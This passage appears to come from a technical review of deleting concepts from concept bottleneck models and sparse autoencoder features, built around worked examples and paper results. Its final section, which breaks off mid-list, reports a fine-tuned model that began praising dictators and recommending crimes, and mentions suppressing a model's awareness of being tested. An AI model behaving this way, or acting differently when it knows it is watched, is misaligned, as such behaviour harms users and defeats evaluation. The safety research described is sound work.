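On the natural photographs in CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty barely reduced the unlabelled information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on such varied data. They also estimated the information with small neural networks, so 0.0% means only that these networks detected none. Even a perfect minimal bottleneck would keep its proxies, because the penalty does not affect associations between the true labels.

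### Deleting "black wings"

Suppose a dataset has 100 birds. Forty are crows, with black wings and a dark colour. Another ten are dark but have wings of another colour, and the other fifty are not dark. The label predictor computes 0.6 × (black wings) + 0.4 × (dark colour) and predicts "crow" if the result is above 0.5. A predictor may split its weight between the two concepts like this if training penalises large weights. An engineer decides that the model must not use the "black wings" concept.

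| | 40 crows | 10 other dark birds | 50 birds that are not dark | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor | crow (1.0) | other (0.4) | other (0) | 100 |
| Frozen, "black wings" fixed at 0 | other (0.4) | other (0.4) | other (0) | 60 |
| Frozen, fixed at its average of 0.4 | crow (0.64) | crow (0.64) | other (0.24) | 90 |
| Frozen, fixed at 1 | crow (1.0) | crow (1.0) | crow (0.6) | 40 |
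| Retrained on "dark colour" alone | crow (0.8) | crow (0.8) | other (0) | 90 |

With the predictor frozen, the result depends on which constant replaces the "black wings" score. At 0 or 1, every bird gets the same answer, so the answers carry no information about wings. At the average value, the predictor labels every dark bird a crow, which includes all the birds with black wings and only 10 of the other 60. A bird's own "black wings" score no longer affects its answer, but the answers still closely track black wings because dark color is a proxy for them.

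Retraining gives the same answers, but by learning a new weight on dark colour. The original weight was too small for the predictor to label a bird a crow from dark colour alone. The new weight is 0.8, the share of dark birds that are crows.

Bottleneck leakage can restore the remaining accuracy. Suppose the "dark colour" score is 0.99 for dark birds with black wings, 0.51 for other dark birds and 0.01 for birds that are not dark. A retrained predictor can then identify all 100 birds correctly by setting its threshold at 0.75. Knowing only whether each bird is dark allows 90 correct answers, and the extra information in the score accounts for the other ten.

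*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduces CBDebug, a method that addresses both the remaining signal and the loss of accuracy. A person marks the concepts that the model should not use, such as the background in bird photographs. CBDebug then uses the model's scores for those concepts to change the training data before retraining.

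CBDebug gives extra weight to training images that break the unwanted association. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, and 95% of land birds appear on land. Waterbirds on land are 2.5% of the data but would be 25% if bird and background were independent, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water get a weight of about 0.53. CBDebug estimates these weights with a classifier that distinguishes the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. Because training becomes unstable when a few images have very large weights, it also pastes in material from the opposite background, for example adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water.

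Across two kinds of bottleneck and several datasets with known unwanted associations, the method improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. Like Ghili and colleagues' remedy for sensitive attributes, it uses the unwanted concept during training to keep it out of the decisions. The method needs data with exceptions to the unwanted association. No weighting could separate crows from black wings in the example above, where every crow has black wings and no other bird does.

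### Pruning a concept from a post-hoc bottleneck

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build a bottleneck from a trained network. For each concept, they fit a linear classifier to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, and use the direction that separates the two groups. The concept's score is the projection of the network's representation onto that direction, and a sparse linear predictor uses the scores to predict the class. They can therefore prune a concept from a class by setting one weight to zero, without retraining.

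In a test on a model that relied on an association that did not hold in new images, pruning produced almost half the improvement that fine-tuning on the new kind of data did. Pruning needed none of that data, so deletion did much of what its designers wanted. But accuracy on new images does not show whether the other scores still contained information about the concept. If the directions for "dog" and "sofa" have a cosine of 0.5, a representation that lies one unit along "dog" also gets a "sofa" score of 0.5, and pruning "dog" does not change that score.

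The hybrid version of the model also has a side channel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the linear predictor on the concept scores, then fit a second predictor to its remaining errors using the complete representation. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the original network was right 70.1% of the time, the bottleneck with 170 concepts 52.0%, and the hybrid 68.0%, so the side channel recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pruning helped the hybrid less than the plain bottleneck, which the researchers explain by saying that the side channel may still contain the pruned concept. An engineer can switch off the side channel but would lose the accuracy it added.

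*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) restricts the possible routes in advance. The designer draws a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes, and the network has no connections outside it. In the paper's clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on one concept, "tops". A predictor retrained after a deletion could not shift its weight to a proxy that has no link to the class. The model can also include a side channel, and a penalty discourages it from relying too heavily on that channel, but the concept graph does not control this route.

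### Passing an edit on to correlated concepts

Several designs update the other scores when a person changes one. In stochastic bottlenecks, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) model the concepts' logits as jointly normal, with a learned covariance matrix. If someone confirms that a bird has black wings, the model also raises the probability that the bird is dark. Concept realignment, by Singhi and colleagues (2024), likewise adjusts the remaining scores after a correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues pass changes along their graph, so correcting "clothes" can change "tops".

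These methods aim to make each correction more useful, but in principle they could also pass on a deletion. When two quantities are jointly normal, changing the first from w to w′ shifts the expected value of the second by k(w′ − w), where k is their covariance divided by the variance of the first. Take the 100 birds again, with logits of +2 for "present" and −2 for "absent". The value of k in these data is 5/6. An engineer fixes "black wings" at 0 for every bird and passes the change on:

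| | "Dark colour" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crows | 2 | 0.33 |
| Other dark birds | 2 | 3.67 |
| Birds that are not dark | −2 | −0.33 |

Birds with and without black wings now both average 0.33, so the deleted concept is linearly guarded in this score across the whole population. But among dark birds, those with black wings score 0.33 and the others 3.67, though both groups scored 2 before the deletion. Propagating the deletion has created conditional leakage, as LEACE did with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. A real stochastic bottleneck learns its own covariance, so its numbers would differ.

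### The case for some bottleneck leakage

Most research on editing bottlenecks concerns corrections, which supply a concept's true value to make the decision more accurate. A deletion is meant to stop the decision from depending on that value. Both work only if the decision gets its information about the concept from that concept's score. If correcting a score hardly changes a model's decisions, the model probably gets the information elsewhere, and setting the score to a constant will not remove it.

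Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that bottleneck leakage can make corrections fail but argues that it doesn't have to. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model that uses only the labelled concepts cannot reliably recognise reptiles. To be accurate, it must get the missing information from the image by some other route. He calls bottleneck leakage benign if the representation can be split into a part that people edit and a residual R, and if two conditions hold:

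- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residual contains everything useful for the task that the concept labels lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where C̄ᵢ is the editable part for concept i and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The editable part must add as much about the decision as the true label does.

To encourage both, he adds an intervention loss to training, which is the model's task loss when the true labels replace all its concept scores. He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency if interventions are already localised and the label predictor is flexible enough. He also expects it to encourage localisation, because it is easier for a network to learn to use the true labels it receives than to store the same concepts again elsewhere.

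The test used CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compared a leaky hybrid model, which had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its 22 concept scores, with an independently trained bottleneck that had no side channel.

| | Hybrid with intervention loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Corrections also improved the hybrid's accuracy, but they did not when he trained a large hybrid without the intervention loss. He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points, which shared 4.45. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

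This is good evidence that a model can have a large side channel and still use its labelled concepts, but it doesn't show that an engineer could delete one of those concepts. Sufficiency sets a minimum for what the residual must contain but no maximum. Localisation rules out a full copy of "black wings" in the residual if the concept adds information about the species that the other labels lack, because the score would add nothing to a residual that held a full copy. But if the other labels already provide all the information about the species that "black wings" carries, both sides of the condition are zero, and the residual may contain a full copy. Such a model would meet the definition of benign, but deleting the score would not remove the concept.

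Parisini and colleagues had earlier raised doubts about a related design, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. They cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concept labels from CUB hardly changed the accuracy of such models. They also question whether these models must be using concepts as intended if their decisions improve after corrections. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the one that matches the truth. In their experiments on CUB and one artificial dataset, the matching vectors contained more information about the task than the others, so selecting them could improve the decision for reasons unrelated to the concept. This objection does not apply directly to the hybrid above, where a correction only sets a number to 0 or 1.

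Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that bottleneck leakage can help models learn shortcuts, with consequences for fairness and privacy. He leaves this aside as a general problem of neural networks, but it is the main concern for someone who wants to delete a sensitive concept.

### Correct values that make decisions worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already noted that these conditions alone do not make a model respond well, because the label predictor also matters.

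The proof uses a labelled concept C and an unlabelled factor U, which are independent fair coin flips. The correct output is Y = C + bU, where b is a constant greater than 1. The model's concept score Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. The model's residual Z is 1 if exactly one of Ĉ and U is 1, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can therefore recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ, even when Ĉ is wrong.

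Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct output is 1. If the model wrongly sets Ĉ to 0, then Z is also 0. Because Ĉ and Z match, the predictor computes U as 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person then corrects Ĉ to 1, the residual Z stays at 0 and the two no longer match. The predictor now computes U as 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10.

With p = 0.01, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency fails by only 0.08 bits out of 1. By the theorem, the harm can be arbitrarily large however small the sufficiency gap is, but only if b grows as p shrinks. For a fixed b, the harm disappears as the model's mistakes disappear.

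Deleting the concept from this model would cause a different kind of harm. If an engineer fixes Ĉ at a constant, the deletion succeeds, but only the residual is left, and on its own it contains no information about either C or U. The deletion therefore unintentionally removes the unlabelled factor U, which matters more to the output than C does.

Verghese and colleagues also point out that people rarely check every concept. The intervention loss trains a model for the case where all the scores are correct, which gives little indication of how it behaves when only some are. If only one of a bird's scores is corrected, the resulting combination of values may be one that never occurred in the label predictor's training. Fixing a deleted concept at a constant can create such combinations too.

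They therefore propose a monotonic loss, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases its task loss:

average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

Training samples how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are, and which concept comes next. The penalty adjusts the residual and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

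One experiment used artificial data with five labelled concepts and tested every order in which a person could correct them. When the model was trained without either loss, 84% of the orders had a point at which it did worse on average than before any correction. Correcting all five concepts did more harm when the decision depended more on unlabelled concepts.

For CUB, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available and trained three hybrids on each. They tested every model on the same 512 random correction orders. In the table, harm is the increase in average task loss compared with making no corrections, so a negative value is an improvement.

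| | Neither loss | Intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after correcting all concepts | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | not stated |
| Largest harm after correcting some | not stated | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful step on the way | not stated | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

As intended, the intervention loss meant that correcting every concept now helped on average. But nearly every order of corrections still included a point where the model did worse than with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm by 93%. About half the orders still had a harmful step, but the harm was very small. Species accuracy hardly changed, while the concept scores were slightly less accurate than without either loss.

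These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction that counts as safe may still make the decision worse for a particular bird. Neither loss trains the model for deletion, because both always supply the concept's true value. A similar loss could supply a constant instead and penalize any remaining dependence on the concept, but Verghese and colleagues did not test one.

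## Does switching off sparse autoencoder features remove a concept?

Switching off sparse autoencoder features can change a language model's behaviour drastically, but there is much less evidence that it removes information about a concept. Some of that information may remain in features with other labels or in the reconstruction error.

### What an ablation subtracts

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a representation x into feature activations f, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an approximation x̂:

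f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The approximation is therefore a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The function σ sets most activations to zero. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes negative values, a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes values below a learned threshold, and a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest.

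The reconstruction error is the difference ε = x − x̂. To ablate a set S of features, researchers usually set their activations to zero, decode the rest and add ε back. Everything except the ablated features then cancels out, which gives the formula in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026):

x̃ = x − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features i in S)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i. An ablation therefore subtracts only what the chosen features added. LEACE and INLP delete a direction from every input, but ablating an inactive feature leaves the representation unchanged, even if it has a component along the feature's direction.

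Researchers add the error back because leaving it out would itself disturb the model. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders' error made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's representations, and removing it from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model.

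The reconstruction error may still contain a trace of the concept. Suppose one number in a representation is 1.2 for women and 0 for men, and the "female" feature reproduces only 1.0 of the 1.2. Ablating the feature removes the 1.0 but leaves 0.2 for women and 0 for men, so a new probe can separate them unless noise hides the difference. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that reconstruction quality therefore limits what an analysis of features can establish.

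### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the error can be partly predicted from the original representation. Using about 247,000 representations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the researchers showed that a linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. This suggests that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

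The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a given sparsity, and larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. A second autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part found less interpretable features, so that part probably contains fewer concepts that a bigger dictionary would pick up. Both parts affected the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

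Engels and colleagues did not test whether the error contains any particular named concept, but *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) gives a reason to expect that it sometimes does. Training minimises squared error, so capturing a concept that shifts the representation by 3 units can lower the loss by 9, while capturing one that shifts it by 0.3 can lower the loss by only 0.09. Because only a limited number of features can be active, training tends to neglect the weaker concept. The paper presents this argument as motivation, not as a theorem about trained autoencoders, because the argument assumes that errors on different concepts are uncorrelated.

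The reconstruction error doesn't always contain enough information to preserve a behaviour. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Ablating a few features eliminated this ability even when they left all the errors in place, whereas they had to ablate hundreds of individual neurons to get the same effect.

### Split and absorbed features

A concept can also remain in features that nobody switched off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letter of a word as the concept because the correct label is always known. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lower-case "l", which is ordinary feature splitting. An engineer can find the second feature by checking whether a probe improves when given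 two features instead of one, and can then ablate both.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another autoencoder had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component before ablating the feature, the ablation had no significant effect.

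Absorption occurs because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with two separate features takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the directions reproduces the word just as well with one activation of about 1.41. If training penalises the total activation, the combined feature incurs a smaller penalty, provided that the "starts with S" feature stays off for this word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept always implies another. They also produced absorption in an artificial dataset with four concepts, where it appeared as soon as one concept occurred only together with another.

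"Actress" implies "female" just as "short" implies "starts with S". If an autoencoder has absorbed "female" into an "actress" feature, switching off "female" leaves gender readable in biographies of actresses. Switching off both features would also delete the profession.

The researchers found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so making the dictionary bigger may reduce the error but worsen absorption. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main features were completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect. A concept without its own feature may still be readable from a combination of other features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that, in an image model, features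 learned from other classes could partly detect tench, a fish left out of the autoencoder's training data.

### Steering one feature moves several concepts

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences that varied in voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and subject area (four). They could set how strongly two values, such as "positive" sentiment and the subject "science", were correlated in the 382,459 training sentences. They tested several types of autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

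Although a probe needed about ten features per concept, most features predicted only one concept, so changing a feature should affect one concept at most. To test that, the researchers took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the reconstruction error back and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how far each concept moved. Selectivity is then

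(change in the intended concept) / (sum of the changes in the other concepts)

The table shows the average selectivity, with the best feature's in brackets. A selectivity of 1 means that the feature moved its own concept as much as all the other concepts together. An SSAE is an autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of representations.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
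|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

These numbers look worse than they are, because the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine other concept values. If eight others each moved half as far as the intended one, selectivity would be 0.25. The side effects were still widespread, but correlation in the training data does not seem to be the main cause, since average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

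Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Additivity lets an engineer predict the side effects of several edits, but each feature can still change concepts it was not meant to touch. Suppose feature A, meant for "past tense", raises the score for "past tense" by 3 and the score for "positive" by 2, and feature B raises only "positive", by 4. Steering both raises "past tense" by 3 and "positive" by 6, as addition predicts, but 2 of those 6 points come from feature A.

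The experiment turned features up far beyond their normal range. Switching a feature off is a smaller change and may have smaller side effects. The sentences also came from a simple grammar, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested deletion more directly with SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and ablates those irrelevant to its task. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's representations to distinguish professors from nurses in the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could predict the labels from gender as well as from profession.

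The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier, looked at the texts on which each was most active, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They ablated these 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as woman and "professor" as man. A score of 50% means the answers had no relationship to gender.

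| | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst group's profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, and the people who chose the features used no balanced data. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the data used to retrain the classifier, so the retrained classifier could have gone back to using any gender information that was easy to read, but it used profession instead. This suggests that the ablation had made gender harder to read than profession, though it does not show that gender was gone. Marks and colleagues did not train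 a new probe to predict gender from the edited representations.

Two later papers repeated the test with other tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoders with ones specialised in rarer concepts and raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. The new features accounted for some of the variance previously left in the reconstruction error, so that error had contained information the classifier could use. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method, CircuitLasso, to find the relevant features. In three language models, CircuitLasso used fewer features than SHIFT and achieved comparable profession accuracy, while the classifier's predictions matched gender close to 50% of the time.

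### Scoring autoencoders by what they can delete

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. A language model takes over the job of judging which features are irrelevant, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right concept − original accuracy)

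For the figures in the table above, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored better than standard ReLU ones, and a single good autoencoder could do well, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed many.

SHIFT requires data in which two concepts are correlated. For other datasets, Karvonen and colleagues proposed targeted probe perturbation. They train one probe for each class, ablate up to 50 features that contribute most to one of the probes, and check whether that probe gets worse while the others do not. In *SAEBench* (2025), which includes both tests in a standard set of benchmarks, the score is based on averages:

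(average accuracy loss of the targeted probes) − (average accuracy loss of the other probes)

If ablating the features for "nurse" lowers the "nurse" probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, that ablation contributes 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32 to the score.

A high score shows that an ablation is selective, but not that it erases the concept. The probes are trained before the ablation and stay fixed, so the "nurse" probe may fail even though a newly trained one would succeed. The benchmark also does not show that training the autoencoder was necessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared an autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B with groups of the model's own dimensions, chosen without training. Removing a concept took several of these groups, but with enough of them the removal was as selective as with the autoencoder, and more selective at the largest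 number of ablated features.

### Turning features down instead of off

Zeroing a feature also removes whatever it contributes to other concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues measured how much autoencoder features overlap across concepts. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma 2 2B itself, about 38% of these units were shared by all four, compared with about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features.

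Shared features may still respond to different concepts with different strengths. The researchers' method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), uses this to decide how far to turn a feature down. It estimates how likely each activation is under each concept and multiplies the activation by

1 − P(target concept | activation)

with all concepts assumed equally common beforehand. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and this value is three times as likely for texts about sport as for all other subjects combined. The probability of sport is then 0.75, so deleting "sport" reduces the activation to 1. An activation typical only of business news would stay as it is. APP also leaves activations alone if they are more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average, because the estimates are unreliable there.

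The researchers compared editing autoencoder features with editing the units of the original models, Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They scored each edit by how much more it harmed recognition of the target concept than of the other concepts. Editing autoencoder features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP but in only 19 of 40 with ordinary zeroing, so the advantage depended on the editing method. APP also did the least damage to the models' general ability to predict text.

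Fereidouni and colleagues measured how accurately and confidently a model identifies the concept after the edit. A feature whose activation drops from 4 to 1 is still active, so a new probe might learn to use the smaller value. APP is better suited to weakening a behaviour than to keeping information from someone who can train on the edited representations.

### Reading French without writing it

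Switching off a feature can stop a model from producing something it still understands. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes switching off a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, also stayed intact.

Whether the ablation worked depends on its purpose. The ablation suits a developer who wants replies in another language, but the model must still have information about French to understand a French text. The researchers conclude that such edits change what a model tends to say but leave its knowledge in place. One possible reason is that some features detect a concept in the input and different ones control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Arad and others that found almost no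 overlap between the two groups.

The choice of autoencoder can also affect the result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single token (a word or part of one). Ablating them significantly lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. The effect was often small. Ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 for only 13% of ordinary-noun features, compared with 58% of number features.

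With LlamaScope, one family of public autoencoders, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Features from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families were much less redundant. Cho and colleagues suspect that training differences caused the gap, since the type of activation function did not explain it. Even the random seed can matter, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found in image models, where only 12% to 70% of features had a counterpart whose ablation had nearly the same effect.

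### Nine features that carry a task

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that ablating a few features can remove an ability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, they gave Gemma 2 2B tasks that it could solve only by using information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of words, so the pair "produce" and "smell" might be labeled "find". The model then had to label a list that contained one of the pairs among other words.

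The researchers looked for features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts. In a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 features, only nine met this condition and a related one for the labelling task. The researchers ablated these nine at the last position of the prompt and added the reconstruction error back. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead ablated nine randomly chosen features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 random choices.

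The table gives accuracy after ablating the selected features, with the average for the random controls in brackets. Accuracy before ablation is always 100%, because the researchers used only prompts that the unedited model answered correctly. Matryoshka is a variant of TopK.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying what followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
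| Labelling pairs of words | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Applying rules about invented categories | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected features mattered more than the controls in all 12 cases. For labelling, neither the error nor the remaining features fully made up for the loss. However, these features support an operation, such as finding the right label in the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether the information needed for that operation was still present.

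Facts may be spread across many more features. A search for the smallest set of features sufficient to control which country the model associates with a city selected 2,828 features in the same TopK autoencoder. The two counts come from different selection methods, so their ratio means little, but they are a reason not to assume that every concept depends on a handful of features.

Hoang and colleagues also ablated single features in many different contexts and compared the effects on the model's output. Few features changed the output in the same direction across contexts. An engineer who tests an ablation on one set of prompts therefore can't assume it will have the same effect on others.

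### Choosing a concept's place during training

Another approach is to decide before training where a concept will be stored. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small, ordinary autoencoders, without large dictionaries, to compress colours into four or five numbers and rebuild the colours from them. During training, a penalty pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first number. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had this label.

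After training, removing the "red" direction from the representations raised the mean squared error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, about what one would expect if the model replaced red with grey. The error for the other test colours did not change. A permanent deletion, which set all the weights for the first number to zero, raised the error for red by 0.33 but also raised the error for cyan by 0.34, because the model was using that number for cyan too.

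The researchers then added a training penalty that pushed all other colours away from the first number. In the new model, permanent deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other test colours intact. This shows that training can reserve a direction for one concept, so that deleting it doesn't damage concepts that would otherwise share that direction.

The test was easy because red, green and blue values varied independently, so red had no proxies, and because the researchers reported results from the most selective of the best models in 60 training runs. In a language model, a reserved place for "female" would not stop the model from storing proxies such as names, pronouns and professions elsewhere.

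### How later layers compensate

Even a well-targeted ablation may have less effect than expected, because later layers offset part of it. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* concluded that this compensation probably has no single mechanism.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes removing a signal gradually to test two explanations for how a later component responds. The component might be a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, or it might have been counteracting the signal all along, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. Complete ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. Under gradual ablation, a backup should stay at its usual level until enough of the signal is gone, whereas opposition should weaken in proportion to the signal.

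The researchers asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claim, with the opposite answer. In every model, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the answer, and they varied the signal λ in those neurons. A λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the true and the false statement, and −1 is the partner's signal. For components further along, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

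contribution = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, so these components opposed the signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. This supports the explanation that the components oppose the signal constantly, rather than the explanation that a backup switches on when the signal is removed.

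In this account, the output drops less partly because the opposition has gone too, which involves no recovered information. The "own" term, by contrast, is what the component contributes when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, so it must come from information elsewhere in the network. There was a lot of this information. Replacing the main neurons' signal with the signal from the opposite statement removed only 53% to 57% of the models' average preference for the right answer.

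Zero is not always neutral on the same scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones. Setting it to zero for every statement removes the difference, but it also puts the activation far on the "true" side of the midpoint, 4. The model may then answer "true" more often. The choice of constant mattered for the "black wings" score in the same way.

The study covers neurons and attention heads, mostly on one task. The researchers chose the later components because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. They did not test whether the same rule holds for ablating a named autoencoder feature. If it does, a small change in the output after an ablation could mean either that the feature hardly mattered or that removing it also switched off the components opposing it.

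## Can deleting concepts help to train and test safer language models?

Safety researchers remove or suppress concepts inside language models to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour during training, or to see how it behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested. Both kinds of edit can change behaviour considerably, but a change in behaviour alone does not show that the named concept was responsible.

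### Removing a concept while a model learns

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small, specialised dataset, can teach a model more than developers intend. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model Betley and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

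Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent such side effects. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and compare its representations with the original model's.
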